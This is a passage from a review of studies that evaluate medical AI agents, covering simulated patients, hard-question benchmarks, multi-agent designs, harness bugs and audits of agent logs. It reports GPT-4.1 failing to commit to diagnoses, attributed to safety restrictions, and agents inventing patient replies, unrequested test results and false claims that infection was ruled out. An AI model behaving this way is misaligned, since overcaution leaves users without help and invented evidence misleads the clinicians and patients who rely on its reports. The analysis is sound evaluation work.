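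The last row shows what training achieved. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards and penalties, so an agent can make up for missed referrals with enough correct diagnoses. Constrained training sets a separate limit on harm:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ ε

Here π is the agent's way of choosing actions, J_R is its expected reward for correct diagnosis and treatment, J_C is the expected cost of errors such as missed referrals, and ε is the highest acceptable cost. The method increases the penalty for errors while their cost exceeds ε. Chen and colleagues capped the penalty to keep training stable, so the method didn't strictly enforce the limit. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 11.8 points, but the agent still failed to refer 82.1% of the patients who needed a referral, compared with 83.6% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

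### How well a simulated patient represents a real one

A simulated patient can describe the same illness in different ways, which allows a comparison that would be impossible with real people. Mohamed and colleagues kept the medical facts fixed and changed only how the patient spoke. This change alone made models 7 to 8 points less accurate with the least educated patients than with the most educated.

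The rules that make simulated patients consistent also make them unlike real ones. In *MedClarify* (2026), a system that generates follow-up questions, the patient can reveal only one fact per answer and cannot name a disease or speculate. Real patients often give a theory and several symptoms in their first sentence. A one-fact rule makes consultations longer, so a limit on turns penalises the agent more than it would in a clinic.

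Language models can also play assigned roles poorly. When Schmidgall and colleagues told GPT-4 to play people with a gender bias, it openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations. Biases of various kinds lowered GPT-4's accuracy as a doctor by at most 4 points, perhaps partly because the model played them mildly.

The choice of patient model has a modest effect. In AgentClinic, accuracy was 52% with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral, and Mohamed and colleagues found differences of no more than 2 points among three newer models. This suggests that the results don't depend on one particular simulator, but all the simulators could still differ from real patients in the same way. The clinicians who reviewed VeriSim rated its patients about 4 out of 5 for realism. Such ratings show that individual conversations are believable, but they don't measure whether difficult patients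 appear as often, or in the same combinations, as they do in practice.

Simulated consultations are better for comparing agents and finding specific weaknesses than for predicting error rates. Accuracy could drop less in real use, because real patients volunteer information, but it could also drop more. Mohamed and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 people in which models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

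## Agent systems compared with single models on hard questions

Long and colleagues paired a model that asks questions with one that checks the evidence. In simulated consultations, this raised accuracy, partly because the pair obtained facts that a single model had missed. Whether an agent architecture improves reasoning when all the facts are already available is a separate question. Few published comparisons test this fairly by giving both sides the same underlying model, the same information, a similar amount of computation and a working harness.

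### Choosing the hard questions

Good models score so highly on ordinary exam questions that any benefit from an agent architecture would be hard to see. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 862 harder multiple-choice questions drawn from eight existing medical datasets. Some papers call this benchmark MedAgentsBench, but it is unrelated to MedAgentBench, the virtual EHR used in the fault-injection experiments.

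The researchers ran a panel of models on the datasets, then took 73 to 100 questions from each dataset or part of a dataset, choosing only those that fewer than half of the models had answered correctly. To check whether models had memorised questions, they gave them the first half of a question and measured how closely the continuation matched the real second half. The matches were weaker for the hard questions than for the full datasets. After four medical students reviewed the questions, the researchers removed 21, five of them because the official answer was wrong.

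GPT-4o answered 88.2% of the full MedQA set correctly but only 32.2% of the hard MedQA questions. The second figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o fails two-thirds of difficult cases in practice. Let x_ij be 1 if model j answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, with N models on the panel. The filter keeps question i only if

(1/N) Σ_j x_ij < 1/2

The panel's average accuracy on the kept questions must therefore have been below 50% when the researchers applied the filter, even if a doctor would find those questions easy.

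Some scores are lower than random guessing would produce. The PubMedQA questions have three possible answers (yes, no or maybe), so guessing would be right a third of the time, but the ten models in the results scored between 8.8% and 16.2% on the hard ones. The filter evidently selects questions on which models give the same wrong answer. Some of these need careful reasoning, and others may have a debatable official answer.

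### Reasoning models and agent frameworks

Shao and colleagues compared two ways of getting more reasoning out of a model. Developers can train it to reason before it answers, as OpenAI did with o1-mini and o3-mini, or they can coordinate several calls to it. In the MedAgents framework, model instances in specialist roles discuss the question. MDAgents also uses several roles but adapts their arrangement to the question's difficulty. Multi-Persona is a simpler method in which one model takes on several personas. The table gives average accuracy on the hard questions.

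| Model | Plain answer | Step-by-step prompt | Multi-Persona | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 25.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

o3-mini with MDAgents scored highest, at 35.2% (35.1% in the paper's text). Shao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and agent frameworks each help and that their benefits add up. This holds when compared with plain answers, since MDAgents added 6.3 points to GPT-4o's score and 7.4 to o3-mini's.

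However, prompting a single model to reason step by step also produces most of that gain. MDAgents beat that prompt with only one of the four models, and MedAgents beat it with none. With o3-mini, MDAgents scored 2.2 points higher than the prompt, and each score varied by about 1 point between runs. MDAgents scored 0.7 points higher than Multi-Persona with the same model.

The filter may also exaggerate every method's gain over plain answers. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time. The question is more likely to enter the hard set if the model happened to get it wrong during filtering. A later attempt will still succeed half the time even if the new method doesn't help, so the method will appear to have improved the model's reasoning. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of difficulty depends on the models they tested. This problem affects comparisons between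 the step-by-step prompt and the agent frameworks less, because both are new attempts.

Reasoning models have a clearer advantage on cost. On its own, o3-mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o with an agent framework, at roughly a tenth of the cost per question. This figure excludes the cost of training o3-mini, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

### Manus and OpenManus

General-purpose agent products have more tools than these discussion frameworks. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested Manus, a commercial system with a planner, an executor and a verifier, and OpenManus, an open-source counterpart that can browse the web, run code and edit files. OpenManus ran on Meta's Llama 4, so its results can be compared with those of Llama 4 alone.

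| Test | System | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 AgentClinic dialogues from exam cases | Llama 4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 |
| | OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1% | 92,954 |
| | OpenManus with physician-assistant instructions | 56.5% | 142,316 |
| | The same, with encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 |
| The 862 hard questions | Llama 4 alone | 23.2% | 276 |
| | OpenManus, unmodified | 30.3% | 29,150 |

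In the dialogues, the best version of OpenManus scored 8.9 points higher than Llama 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the hard questions, a smaller difference of 7.1 points was significant. The number of cases largely explains this. If the two systems' results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

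where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of cases. This gives about 4.8 points for the dialogues and 2.1 for the hard questions. The dialogue result is therefore compatible with no improvement at all, but also with one of 18 points. (Liu and colleagues used a paired test, which is more exact.)

In the dialogues, unmodified OpenManus scored slightly lower than Llama 4, so the architecture alone did not produce the gain. Accuracy rose only after the researchers added instructions and examples written for medical consultations. The study doesn't include Llama 4 with similar instructions, so the effect of the instructions can't be separated from that of the agent loop.

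On the hard questions, giving Llama 4 more room to reason might also have produced much of OpenManus's 7-point gain. The questions average 147 tokens, and Llama 4 used only 276 tokens per question in total, so it had little room to reason before answering. OpenManus could take up to ten steps and search the web. In Shao and colleagues' results, a step-by-step prompt alone added between 3 and 9 points. OpenManus was also not significantly better than GPT-4.1 alone, which scored 28.8%. Manus scored 16.1%, but its underlying model is not public, so there is no baseline for comparison.

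On image-based cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, unmodified OpenManus did worse than Llama 4, the model it runs on. When the doctor agent had to request the images, OpenManus scored 17.5% and Llama 4 alone scored 30.0%. Adding a tool for analysing medical images raised OpenManus's score to 29.2%, but it used about twelve times as many tokens as Llama 4.

The longer process also gave OpenManus more opportunities to invent evidence. Reviewers looked for cases in which it asked a question and assumed the patient's reply, or reasoned from a test result it had never requested. In the potassium case, for example, it could ask about salt substitutes and continue as though the patient had said no. Unmodified OpenManus invented evidence 728 times in the 214 dialogues, and in 69.6% of the dialogues at least one invention got past a filter and affected the diagnosis. The best version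 reduced that to 36.0%.

According to the paper's abstract, safeguards filtered out 89.9% of the inventions. That figure compares the inventions remaining in the improved version with all those produced by the unmodified one. Within any single version, the filter blocked 73% to 85%. Accuracy was not significantly lower in the affected dialogues. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because inventions sometimes prompted the agent to gather more information.

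### Harness errors that look like reasoning errors

GPT-4.1 gave the correct diagnosis in 3 of the 214 exam-case dialogues (1.4%). The older GPT-4 scored 51.6% on similar cases in Schmidgall and colleagues' AgentClinic experiments, so poor diagnostic reasoning is unlikely to explain the low score. The image cases show that the problem was failing to give a diagnosis within the limit of 20 exchanges. GPT-4.1 did this in 93.3% of them when it saw the images at the start, and in 94.1% when it had to request them.

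Accuracy in such a test is the product of two quantities:

accuracy = share of cases answered × accuracy in the answered cases

With images supplied at the start, GPT-4.1 answered 8 of 120 cases (6.7%) and got 4 of those right (50%). Its overall accuracy of 3.3% therefore mainly measures how often it finished. The 50% is not a good estimate of its ability either, because the cases it answered may have been easy.

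Liu and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-4.1's safety restrictions. If these restrictions kept the model from committing to a diagnosis, that is a failing in a clinical agent, but it calls for a different remedy from poor reasoning. The harness may also have contributed. The researchers used a second copy of Llama 4 to convert OpenManus's output into the format the dialogue required, and they describe no such step for the models working alone. MedGemma, Google's medical model, failed to give a diagnosis in any dialogue, although it answered 16.4% of the hard questions correctly.

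Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) caught a similar error before publishing *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*. Their pipeline, Cedar, calls one model five times to predict how a young person's diabetes will develop and cites the chart values behind each prediction. They compared it with a single call to the same model, and repeated the comparison on adult patients from MIMIC-IV. In an early run, the software cut off the single call's output for every patient, so no prediction could be read and the single call scored exactly 0.500.

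The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the scores of a random patient with the outcome and a random patient without it. If every answer is unreadable and receives the same default score, all comparisons are ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.500, the same as for guessing. Cedar scored 0.852 in predicting death within a year, so if the bug had gone unnoticed, its advantage over a single call would have appeared to be 0.352 instead of 0.041. Palacios and colleagues found the error because they had planned mechanical checks on a small batch of patients. A score of exactly 0.500 should always prompt such a check, but a bug that cut off only a third of the answers would be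 much harder to spot.

A harness can also lose part of the question. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) tested a pipeline on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. The initial harness passed on only the user's last message, which discarded earlier messages in 115 cases. In one, a user asked about a diet and then requested a table of permitted foods, but the pipeline received only the request for the table. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score from 50.6% to 58.5% with the same underlying model. Separately, 20 answers in one run were blank. Retries and related repairs cut this to 1, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate added 3 to 4 points.

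### A pipeline with specialist agents

MDIA seems to offer stronger evidence that architecture improves performance. An intake agent with 14 tools gathers information, a router sends the case to one of three specialist agents or a generalist, and other agents write and check the answer. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the pipeline scored 62.7%. GPT-5.4 alone scored 48.1%, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians 59.0%, and answers written by physicians 43.7%.

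Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for TietAI, the maker of the pipeline's software, attribute MDIA's 14.6-point lead over GPT-5.4 to its architecture. But MDIA runs on Google's Gemini models, and the paper gives no score for Gemini alone. The lead therefore combines the effects of a different model, the tools, the instructions and the division of labour.

A more useful comparison is between the intake agent alone, with its tools, and the full pipeline. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the agent alone scored 67.4% and the full pipeline scored 67.7%. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the scores were 57.8% and 61.7%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the developers changed the search instructions between the two runs, so the router, specialists and checker may have added a few points or nothing.

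The final score probably also overestimates performance on new cases. The developers measured successive versions on the same 525 cases and used the results to decide which specialist agents to build. Testing on a small part of the set did not solve this problem, because one change that gained 3.4 points on 50 cases lost 2.5 points on all 525.

Some of the last improvement came from shortening answers to suit the scoring rule. HealthBench Professional deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters, and the developers cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. They estimated that this reduced the deduction by 4.7 points. The score from GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.1 points, which implies that the cuts also removed content worth about 3.6 points. The score from Gemini fell by 1.9 points.

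### Conventional methods

Most of these studies compare language models only with one another. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) also included conventional models trained for each task. For text and records, most of its multi-agent systems ran on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, but ReConcile combined it with two Qwen models. The table gives the best result for each type.

| Task | Measure | Conventional model | Single language model | Multi-agent system |
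|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA questions | Accuracy | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Questions about pathology images | Accuracy | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC-IV) | AUROC | 94.3% | 86.0% | 82.9% |
| Readmission within 30 days (MIMIC-IV) | AUROC | 82.5% | 73.9% | 68.9% |

The conventional models did best on the images and both prediction tasks but were far behind on the MedQA questions. The best single LLMs on the prediction tasks were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are stronger than DeepSeek-V3. ColaCare, a multi-agent system that used only DeepSeek-V3, scored about 6 points higher on each task than DeepSeek-V3 alone, though the gain is uncertain because each task had just 200 patients. Switching to a stronger model helped more, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

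Agent systems had a clearer advantage in analysing hospital data. On 12 tasks that required building a predictive model from one hospital's records, the single model fully succeeded on one and produced no result on six. The agent system OpenManus succeeded on five and produced no result on one. The agent systems could run their code and see what happened, whereas the single model only wrote it, so these results are better evidence for giving a model tools than for using several agents.

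Palacios and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about conventional methods. In young people with type 2 diabetes, Cedar had an average AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.700 for standard machine-learning models and 0.656 for models designed for sequences of visits. The two studies are compatible because their data differ. Many of these patients had missed the relevant laboratory tests, so the conventional models had few examples to learn from, while the language model could draw on general medical knowledge. In predicting hospital deaths from dense intensive-care data in MIMIC-IV, Cedar scored 0.073 below the best conventional model.

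### Why the studies disagree

Shao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues report similar gains from agent systems but judge them differently. On the same 862 questions, MDAgents raised o3-mini's score by 7.4 points and OpenManus raised Llama 4's by 7.1. Shao and colleagues present the improvement as a benefit of agents, while Liu and colleagues call the gains modest and emphasise that OpenManus used about 100 times as many tokens.

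*AI Consilium* (2026) argues that agent systems and single models should be compared using the same amount of computation, because a multi-agent system usually changes several things at once. It also warns that telling a model to act as a cardiologist doesn't give it a cardiologist's competence. One simple way to give a single model more computation is to take a majority vote over repeated runs. On ordinary MedQA questions, this raised DeepSeek-V3's step-by-step score from 87.3% to 89.9%, above every multi-agent system in MedAgentBoard. On the 862 hard questions, it lowered o3-mini's score from 33.0% to 32.3%. The filter for hard questions had selected ones that models tend to get wrong consistently, and voting doesn't help with those.

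How the work is divided also matters. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites an argument by Tran and Kiela that a single agent should do better for the same number of reasoning tokens, because agents pass summaries to one another. If A is the correct answer, X the full record and M a summary made from it, then

I(A; M) ≤ I(A; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the record did, and it may contain less. Tran and Kiela found the expected advantage for single agents on general questions that require several linked facts.

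But a single agent doesn't necessarily use all the information it has, especially in a long task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* also compares the loss from working through a long task with the loss from handing it over, in an experiment on reconciling financial ledgers. Agents that each took five steps did better than one agent at every length tested. An exam question of 147 tokens is too short to benefit from this division of work, but a patient's record over several years might be long enough.

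In hospital prediction, dividing the data among agents can leave no agent with the full patient record. *AgentRx* (Al Jorf and Shamout, 2026) tested agents on intensive-care patients' histories, measurements, chest X-rays and radiology reports. A single agent that saw all the data predicted outcomes better than simple multi-agent systems in which each agent saw one type, and its stated probabilities were closer to the true rates. Palacios and colleagues also split the record among specialist agents, which scored lower than a single call.

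Some of the largest gains in the literature come from tools. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a systematic review of 20 studies in which single agents with tools improved on their underlying models by a median of 53 points. Gains that large are plausible when a task requires a calculator, a database or a current guideline that the model lacks on its own. They are little evidence of how agents would perform on exam questions that already contain the necessary facts.

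Even after these differences are taken into account, the studies disagree about which models benefit from an agent system. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, MDAgents beat a step-by-step prompt only with the strongest model. Palacios and colleagues found that Cedar's extra steps helped only the weakest. Cedar's AUROC was 0.099 higher than a single call's with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, but the two performed about equally with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may be because Cedar checks and averages repeated answers, which helps when single answers are unreliable, while MDAgents relies on discussion, which helps only if the models can recognise a better argument.

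All the models in these comparisons have since been superseded. Shao and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the most recent same-model comparison in this section used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Sonnet 4.6, the full Cedar pipeline improved AUROC by only 0.009 over a single call, so its main benefit was a set of cited values that a clinician could check. A hospital that runs a smaller model on its own computers has more reason to expect extra steps to improve accuracy, but it should first compare those steps with a step-by-step prompt on the same model.

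## Audits of how agents reach their answers

A score shows whether an answer was right but little about how the agents reached it. Three agents may agree that a potassium result is safe because each checked it, or because two copied the first. To tell these cases apart, researchers read the agents' logs, which record what each agent retrieved and wrote at every step.

### Ten ways a discussion can fail

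In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced MedAgentAudit, a method for finding failures in the discussions between agents. They collected 3,600 logs from six multi-agent systems, including MedAgents and MDAgents, answering six sets of questions, three with only text and three with medical images. GPT-5.2 read 720 of the logs alongside the correct answers and labelled each error it found, giving a reason and a quotation. Two clinical experts then merged the labels into ten failure types.

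Two clinical experts independently annotated another 360 logs to check that the list was complete. They found no failure outside the list and agreed fairly well on which types occurred (Cohen's kappa 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The list may still be incomplete for other kinds of agent. These systems discussed exam-style questions and had no patient records to search, so failures such as accepting an outdated test result could not appear.

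The main study covered 14,400 cases. Each system answered 100 questions from each set with each of four models. An auditor based on Gemini 3 Flash read the discussion at fixed steps and decided whether each relevant failure had occurred, without influencing the agents. Some cases had no discussion to audit (MDAgents, for example, sent about 80% of its cases to a single agent), so the auditor checked at most 12,451 cases for any one failure type.

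The researchers also tested the auditor. For each failure type, they drew 20 steps that it had flagged and 20 that it had not. Three clinicians judged every step without knowing whether the auditor had flagged it, and the majority view counted as correct. The clinicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flags and found failures in 6 of the 200 unflagged steps.

| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases | Flags clinicians confirmed |
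|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Unsupported observation | 16.63% | 13 of 20 |
| | Ignoring the image or other required input | 4.59% | 17 of 20 |
| Discussion | Roles that don't suit the question | 22.71% | 19 of 20 |
| | No specialist reasoning from a specialist role | 42.73% | 12 of 20 |
| | Repeating initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 |
| | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 14 of 20 |
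| Final decision | Overruling a correct minority | 5.11% | 14 of 20 |
| | Deferring to a named role | 28.76% | 13 of 20 |
| | Ignoring contradictions between agents' reasons | 5.48% | 17 of 20 |
| | Changing position between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% | 16 of 20 |

Unsupported observations, such as a lesion that isn't in the image, occurred mainly with images, in 36.1% of cases from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, compared with 3.5% of MedQA cases. On images, the rate ranged from 8.4% with Gemini 3 Flash to 58.1% with the small model Qwen3-VL. Gemini may read images better, but it was also the auditor's model, and an auditor that misreads an image in the same way as the agent won't flag the error.

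Deferring to a named role means accepting an answer because of who gave it. The category also includes favouring long or technical-sounding answers. In one case, two specialist agents chose option A for a pelvic scan, but the agent combining the specialists' answers followed the one labelled "Radiology" and answered B. The label was a poor reason to prefer that answer, because every agent in a system ran on the same model.

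The opposite error occurred in another case, where a radiology agent correctly saw that the brain's fluid-filled ventricles were enlarged, but the final answer followed two agents that called them normal. Such suppression of a correct minority affected 5.11% of cases. That figure probably understates the danger, because its denominator includes audited cases with no correct minority. The share of correct minorities that were overruled would be more informative.

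### From a misread image to a false consensus

In one case, an early misreading spread through the agents' discussion of a specimen image from PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. One agent chose the correct option, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as a "surgical exposure", as if it showed an operation. Later agents built on this description instead of returning to the image, and all the agents ended up agreeing on the wrong option, B.

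Zhu and colleagues use the term "false consensus" for agreement that looks like independent confirmation but comes from agents repeating one another. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If they work independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If two of them copy the first, a unanimous answer looks the same to a clinician but is right only 80% of the time.

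In the log, the misreading came before the wrong answer, and later agents repeated it. The misreading is therefore a plausible cause, but the agents might have chosen B for another reason. Rerunning the discussion with a corrected description of the image would test this.

### Is repeating a view a failure?

The auditor found repetition in 98.42% of the cases it checked for this problem. It flagged a step when an agent restated its earlier conclusion without adding information, correcting anything or checking the case again. In one example, the question was whether a study supported a technique for all its patients. The benefit appeared in only 52 of 240 patients, so the correct answer was "maybe". A reviewing agent kept repeating the contrast between those 52 patients and the rest, but never checked whether this contrast answered the question about all patients.

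But an agent that is right and has nothing to add should repeat its view. On MedQA, where most of the models answered more than 90% of questions correctly, the auditor flagged repetition in 99% of cases. Repetition can't explain why some cases go wrong if it occurs in nearly all of them, right or wrong. The case-level figure also counts any case in which a single agent repeats itself once, and many of these systems ask several agents to review each answer. The rate per step was 86.89%.

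Repetition among agents shows that a second agent's agreement adds little evidence. Judging whether discussion is harmful would require knowing how often it corrects a wrong first answer and how often it overturns a right one.

### What the auditor's errors do to the rates

The clinicians' checks allow a rough correction of the rates. Let r be the share of steps that the auditor flags, p the share of flags that clinicians confirm, and m the share of unflagged steps in which clinicians find a failure. The corrected rate is

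p × r + m × (1 − r)

When agents' views were first combined, the auditor flagged deference to a named role in 35.30% of steps. Clinicians confirmed 13 of 20 such flags and found no missed failures, so the corrected rate is about 23%. The same correction lowers the repetition rate from 87% to about 75% of steps.

Correcting for the auditor's errors raises the rate of unsupported observations from 10.4% of steps to about 16%. Clinicians confirmed 13 of 20 flags but also found failures in 2 of 20 unflagged steps, and nearly 90% of all steps were unflagged. The 16% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two missed failures, but it shows that the auditor's errors don't all push the rates in one direction. The paper reports that the auditor caught 87% of unsupported observations, but half the steps in the sample used for that figure were flagged. With the study's actual mix of steps,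 the auditor would have caught only about 43%.

The auditor flagged deference to a named role in 35.30% of syntheses in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. But the number of syntheses fell from 4,802 to 310 and then 96, because most discussions ended once the agents agreed. The later rounds therefore contain the cases with the most disagreement, which may have been prone to deference from the start. Testing whether discussion itself increases deference would require following the same 96 cases through all three rounds.

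### Better answers with no fewer false claims

Multi-agent systems sometimes answer more accurately than single models, and readers may take this as a sign that their explanations are more reliable too. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, measured the two separately. They compared a single model with three designs:

- In the panel, three specialists answer separately, and a moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
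- In the debate, three agents revise their answers over two rounds after reading one another's, and another agent makes the final decision.
- In the hierarchy, three agents propose answers, three more refine them, and one combines the results.

Four models each worked through 200 exam questions, 200 questions about discharge notes and 200 summaries to check for unsupported statements. The researchers split each written rationale into single factual claims, and a separate model judged them. A hallucination was a claim that the source or medical references contradicted, a claim on the exam questions that no reference could settle, or a claim that contradicted another in the same rationale. With h_i hallucinated claims out of n_i in rationale i, and N rationales, the rate is

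(1/N) Σ_i h_i / n_i

Collaboration raised the task score in 23 of 36 comparisons with a single model. The hallucination rate clearly changed in only 12 of the 36. It fell in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and rose in eight, all with the other three models. Using seven agents instead of three made little difference.

To find out why the models differed, Jang and colleagues showed each model the errors flagged in its single-model rationales and asked it to answer again. The table gives the average change in the share of hallucinated claims, in percentage points.

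| Model | Change from working in a group | Change after seeing its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.7 | +0.3 |

The models that corrected themselves best also did best in a group. This is plausible because in all three designs, a model revises text written by copies of itself. But with only four models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. Correcting a marked error is easier than finding one, which may explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-flash used the feedback well but gained nothing from collaboration.

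The reductions after feedback are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers reran only answers with flagged errors, and some of those errors would have disappeared in a second attempt anyway. A control group of rewrites without feedback would have shown how many. The judgments are also uncertain. Two of the researchers agreed on only 64% of the factual claims they both labelled, and the judging model's labels matched theirs about as well as their labels matched each other's.

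A further experiment changed only the model that combined the weak models' proposals. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with GPT-5.4-mini in that role cut the share of contradicted claims on the exam questions from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini removed the weak models' errors, but their proposals did not improve on the 4.2% rate it achieved alone.

### Scoring the investigation and the verdict

The agents in both studies received all the evidence at the start. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, audited agents that had to find it in hospital records. The test consists of 25 types of clinical review, each applied to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, for 750 cases in total. One asks whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, judged by creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The agent must choose one of four verdicts:

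- **Yes**, if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL, or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level.
- **No**, if at least two results from those 48 hours show no such rise.
- **Indeterminate: Lack of Data**, if, for example, there is no earlier level to compare with.
- **Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous**, if, for example, the patient is on dialysis, so creatinine no longer reflects how well the kidneys work.

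Clinicians also wrote a list of required steps and forbidden shortcuts for each type of review. One forbidden shortcut is to treat the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. GPT-5.5 compared each agent's report and log with this list, crediting a step described in the report only if the log confirmed it. This audit goes further than the reasoning scores in OncoRounds, which could be high even when a model had requested too little evidence.

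Each required step has a weight w of 1 or 2, and each forbidden shortcut a weight of −1 or −2. With z = 1 if the agent took the step or shortcut and 0 if it didn't, the process score is

max(0, Σ w·z / sum of the positive weights)

If the required steps are worth 10 points, an agent that earns 8 but loses 2 for a forbidden shortcut scores 0.6. A second measure, defect-free accuracy, counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no forbidden shortcut.

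Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems. The last two columns show how often a system gave a definite verdict when it should have deferred, and how often it deferred when a definite verdict was possible.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Definite verdict, should have deferred | Deferred, should have decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
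| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but about a fifth of its correct verdicts involved a forbidden shortcut. It was also the least likely of the 16 systems to give a definite verdict when it should have deferred, so the two kinds of failure don't always occur together.

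The verdicts treated as correct are open to dispute. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided them by majority vote using the full criteria, and clinicians settled the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Clinicians also reviewed a sample of 70 cases with a majority and gave the same verdict in 64. But they worked from the models' reports and did not search the records themselves, so they could have missed evidence that all three models had missed. GPT-5.5, which scored highest, had also voted on the correct verdicts.

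### Deferring in the wrong cases

All 16 systems failed to defer when they should have at a higher rate than they deferred unnecessarily. They gave definite verdicts in 21.3% to 55.3% of the cases that called for deferral, and deferred in 7.3% to 16.5% of the others. This pattern resembles the humility deficit in multiple-choice questions. It also held in a subset of 148 cases, a larger share of which called for deferral.

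Judging by the published rates, seven of the 16 systems deferred too often overall, although Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the systems defer too rarely. The rates imply that 150 cases called for deferral and 600 for a definite verdict. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave a definite verdict in about 48 cases where it should have deferred, and deferred needlessly in about 63. In total, it deferred in about 165 cases, slightly more than the 150 that called for it. Telling such systems to defer more would send more answerable cases to clinicians without necessarily catching the ones that need deferral.

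In one case, a patient had cirrhosis, fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. An infection of the fluid could have triggered the confusion, but nobody had sampled the fluid, so the correct verdict was Lack of Data. Thirteen systems gave a definite verdict, and seven of their answers included the false claim that infection had been ruled out. GPT-5.6 Sol identified an important possibility that had not been investigated, then answered "No" with 88% confidence. The three systems that gave the correct verdict had completed none of the required steps, so they may have been right by luck.

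### What logs can and cannot show

Logs are good evidence of what an agent did, because they show which results it requested, what came back and in what order. A reviewer can use them to tell when a report cites a scan that the agent never opened. They are weaker evidence of why the agent reached its verdict, because its stated reason may not be what caused its answer. Llama-3.1-8B's rationale described the parrot's feathers as a red herring, but its answer still relied on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's report likewise included a good reason to defer, but that reason didn't determine the verdict.

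Across the 16 systems in CliniCARE-Bench, those with a higher share of claims supported by the evidence they cited did not reach more accurate verdicts. That share was 96% to 97% for systems using Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and 87% to 88% for those using Anthropic's Claude Code. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the agent software, but Codex ran only OpenAI models, and the judge was also an OpenAI model.

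To test whether a cited fact influenced an answer, researchers can remove or change it and run the agent again. Because answers vary from run to run, they need to repeat both versions and compare how often the answer appears:

effect = P(answer | fact present) − P(answer | fact removed)

Chatrath and colleagues similarly removed all the clinical guidelines and policies that agents cited in their reports, then reran five systems on 148 cases. Accuracy changed by −4.7 to +2.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. The documents may have had little influence on the verdicts, perhaps because the models had already learned the rules in training or because some questions included them. But overall accuracy would also stay the same if removing the documents corrected some verdicts and made as many others wrong.

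## Tests on clinical workflow tasks

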